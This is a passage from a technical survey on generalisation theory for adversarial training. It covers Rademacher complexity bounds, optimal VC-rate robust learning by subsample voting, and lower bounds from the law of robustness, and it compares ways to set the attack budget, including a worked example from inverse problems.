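Theory suggests that a perfect robust fit to the training data need not hurt robustness on new data. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, construct infinitely many large networks that have almost no robust training error and still do well under attack on new data. Their construction needs well-separated classes and a suitable perturbation level, and they do not show that training finds such a network. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) analyses the training of a two-layer transformer and also finds harmless overfitting when the signal in the data is strong enough relative to the noise and the perturbations are not too large.

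### The complexity of the robust loss

A standard way to bound the gap between training and test risk is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random noise. Give each training point a random sign, +1 or −1. For each function in the class, multiply its loss at each point by that point's sign and take the average over the points. The complexity is the largest average any function achieves, averaged over all choices of signs. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

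robust risk ≤ robust training risk + 2 × complexity of the robust losses + 3√(log(2/δ) / 2n).

For a linear classifier, the worst-case margin under a maximum-norm attack of size ε is y w·x − ε‖w‖₁. The second term is the same at every training point, so in the Rademacher complexity it is multiplied by the average of the n random signs, which is typically about 1/√n in size. The adversary therefore increases the complexity by at most ε/√n times the largest ‖w‖₁ in the class.

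That largest value depends on how the class limits its weights. If the Euclidean norm is at most W, then ‖w‖₁ can reach W√d, when all d weights have the same size. If the class limits ‖w‖₁ itself to W, the factor √d disappears. With 60,000 images of 784 pixels, ε = 0.1 and W = 1, the added term is at most 0.011 under the Euclidean limit and 0.0004 under the limit on ‖w‖₁. Yin and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, up to a constant, so the dimension factor is unavoidable for the class with the Euclidean limit. They also prove a lower bound proportional to ε√(d/n) for neural networks whose layers have bounded spectral norms (the most a layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector).

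It is less clear how much this explains about trained networks. In Yin and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, a penalty on absolute weights reduced the gap between robust training and test performance, and more input dimensions widened it. But *Concave Certificates* (2026) reports a larger gap for networks with 196 inputs than for networks with 3,136, also on MNIST. Both results are compatible with the theory, because it bounds the largest gap in a class of functions, not the gap of the function that training finds. On CIFAR-10, as the table above shows, penalising absolute weights did not prevent robust overfitting.

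### Matching worst-case rates

In the worst case over data distributions, learning a robust classifier takes no more examples, up to a constant factor, than learning an ordinary one. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove this for any set of perturbations the adversary might have. Their bound depends on the VC dimension v of the class, which is the largest number of points that its functions can label in every possible way. If some function in the class is perfectly robust, then about

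(v + log(1/δ)) / α

examples are enough for a robust error of at most α with probability 1 − δ. If no function is perfectly robust, α² replaces α, and the guarantee is a robust error within α of the best in the class. Earlier bounds could be exponentially larger in v. Independent work reached the result for the perfectly robust case slightly earlier.

The method that achieves this rate differs from ordinary adversarial training. It forms sub-samples by keeping each training example with probability ½, minimises the robust training risk on every possible sub-sample, and combines the resulting functions by vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri combine the votes from training sets of several sizes to get the high-probability guarantee.

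Voting works because a function trained on a sub-sample can be fooled only on examples that the sub-sample left out. If many examples fooled the vote, many of the functions would each have to make many mistakes. A class of VC dimension v can produce only a limited number of different patterns of mistakes, so a large share of the sub-samples would have to lead to the same pattern and therefore omit the same examples, but too few sub-samples do. Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that if each example is left out in turn and the vote is trained on the rest, it fails on at most 60v of the left-out examples, however large the training set. With v = 10 and 60,000 examples, that is at most 600, or 1%.

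The example with 100 inputs shows why plain adversarial training has no such guarantee. The class of all f_S has VC dimension 1, because no f_S outputs 1 at two points, but minimising the robust training risk could still return a function that the adversary fools on 80% of inputs. If each sub-sample leads to a different f_S, their mistakes fall at different points and the vote removes them all. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2019 that for some classes of VC dimension 1, any method that returns a function from the class can fail, even when a perfectly robust function exists.

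A worst-case rate also gives little information about a particular distribution. Schmidt and co-authors proved that separating two spherical Gaussian classes in d dimensions takes a constant number of examples with ordinary learning but about √d with robust learning. Both results are consistent with the worst-case rate, which allows about d examples in either case because linear classifiers have a VC dimension of about d.

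The rate is uninformative for large networks. These networks can fit arbitrary labels on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, so their VC dimension is at least about 50,000, and the bound on the error exceeds 1. The exact method is also impractical because it requires 2ⁿ sub-samples. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest looking for variants of adversarial training that use the same idea.

### Smooth functions that fit noise

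*Does Order Matter* connects the robust gap to the law of robustness, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of functions that fit noisy labels. Suppose f has Lipschitz constant L and the labels have noise variance σ². An adversary can change the output by at most Lε, so under squared loss the robust training risk is at most (√(clean training risk) + Lε)². On new data no function has a risk below σ². Therefore

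robust test risk − robust training risk ≥ σ² − (√(clean training risk) + Lε)².

If σ² = 0.25, the clean training risk is 0.04, and Lε = 0.1, then the robust training risk is at most 0.09 and the gap is at least 0.16.

A gap of this size requires a function class with enough Rademacher complexity, but classes of functions with a small Lipschitz constant have low complexity when n is large. The paper concludes that L must be at least of order n^(1/d), the same order as in earlier work without an adversary. For functions with small robust loss, the bound also depends on ε.

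The result is weak for images because n^(1/d) is only about 1.01 with 60,000 images of 784 pixels. The gap in the inequality also arises because fitting noise makes the training risk too low, so it would exist even if the test risk never rose. It therefore does not explain why robust test error gets worse during training.

### Choosing the budget and the weight

Most experiments on images set ε to the size of attack that the model should withstand, such as 8/255 on CIFAR-10, regardless of the amount of training data. But a larger ε requires more data. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is severe at larger values of ε, up to 8/255, but fairly mild at 2/255.

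Giving the penalty a separate weight λ, like β in TRADES, lets the attack budget ε describe the threat while λ sets how much clean accuracy to give up. One can choose λ by attacking held-out images, as is done for early stopping. However, λ cannot make up for an ε that is too small. If the loss is flat around an input and only starts to rise at distance 0.05, the penalty at ε = 0.04 is zero whatever λ is.

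A third option derives the budget from sampling error. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy ask how far the training distribution would have to move for the true parameters to become optimal for it. They call this distance, as a function of the parameters, the Wasserstein profile. They then choose a budget that is at least as large as the distance for the true parameters with, say, 95% probability.

The simplest case is estimating a mean from 10,000 measurements with standard deviation 1. Under squared loss, the optimal estimate is the average of the data. The smallest change to the data that makes the true mean optimal is to shift every measurement by the difference between the true mean and the average. That difference is below 1.96/√10,000, or about 0.02, in 95% of samples, so the method sets the budget ε to 0.02. Halving ε takes four times as much data. In linear regression, the method gives a budget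 that shrinks at a similar rate. Like the budget described earlier for adversarial training, it can be set without knowing the noise level.

Covering the distance to the entire true distribution would take a much larger budget. *Concave Certificates* gives the order of this budget as n^(−1/d), which is 0.99 for 60,000 images of 784 pixels, compared with 0.004 for 1/√n. The profile method avoids this by protecting only the parameters. Its budget shrinks as the training set grows, which suits sampling error but not an attacker, who does not get weaker with more training data. The budget also shrinks slightly too fast for the theorem of Lunk and colleagues on two-layer networks, which needs ε to be large compared with 1/√n.

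### A budget equal to the noise level

When the perturbation is measurement noise, its level can set ε directly, as in inverse problems such as reconstructing an image from X-ray measurements. The task is to recover x from y = Ax + noise, where A is a known operator. If A multiplies one component of x by a small number s, dividing the measured component by s recovers it but also multiplies its noise by 1/s. Regularisation therefore restores only part of such components.

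In *Explainable Learning Based Regularization of Inverse Problems*, Burger, Kabri and colleagues learn the factor by which to multiply each measured component. An adversary may perturb the measurement by up to ε, which equals the noise level. They prove that as ε goes to zero, the average worst-case error in the recoverable part of x also goes to zero, which makes adversarial training a convergent regularisation in the terminology of inverse problems.

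The best factors have a formula if the adversary may change every measured component by up to ε. Let m be the average absolute value of a component of x in the training data, v its average square, and t = ε/s. Training restores the component fully if t ≤ m and drops it if t ≥ v/m. In between, it restores the share

(v − tm) / (v − 2tm + t²).

For a standard normal component, m is about 0.80 and v is 1. The table compares this with training on random noise of standard deviation 0.1, which minimises the average squared error:

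| s | Share restored, adversary with ε = 0.1 | Share restored, random noise | Share restored, adversary with ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |

The pattern resembles the one-point regression example. Adversarial training leaves a component unchanged when ε is below one threshold and removes it entirely when ε is above another, while training on random noise shrinks every component a little, as ridge regression does. As ε falls, it drops below the first threshold for more components, which is why the method converges.

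The proofs rely on a linear reconstruction that treats each component separately, so they do not extend to neural networks. For the adversary in the table, Burger and colleagues also state that the error vanishes on new data from any other distribution with finite average squared size. This requires every component to be nonzero somewhere in the training data, a condition the theorem omits. Otherwise, the formula sets the missing component's factor to zero at every ε, and the reconstruction never recovers that component in new data.
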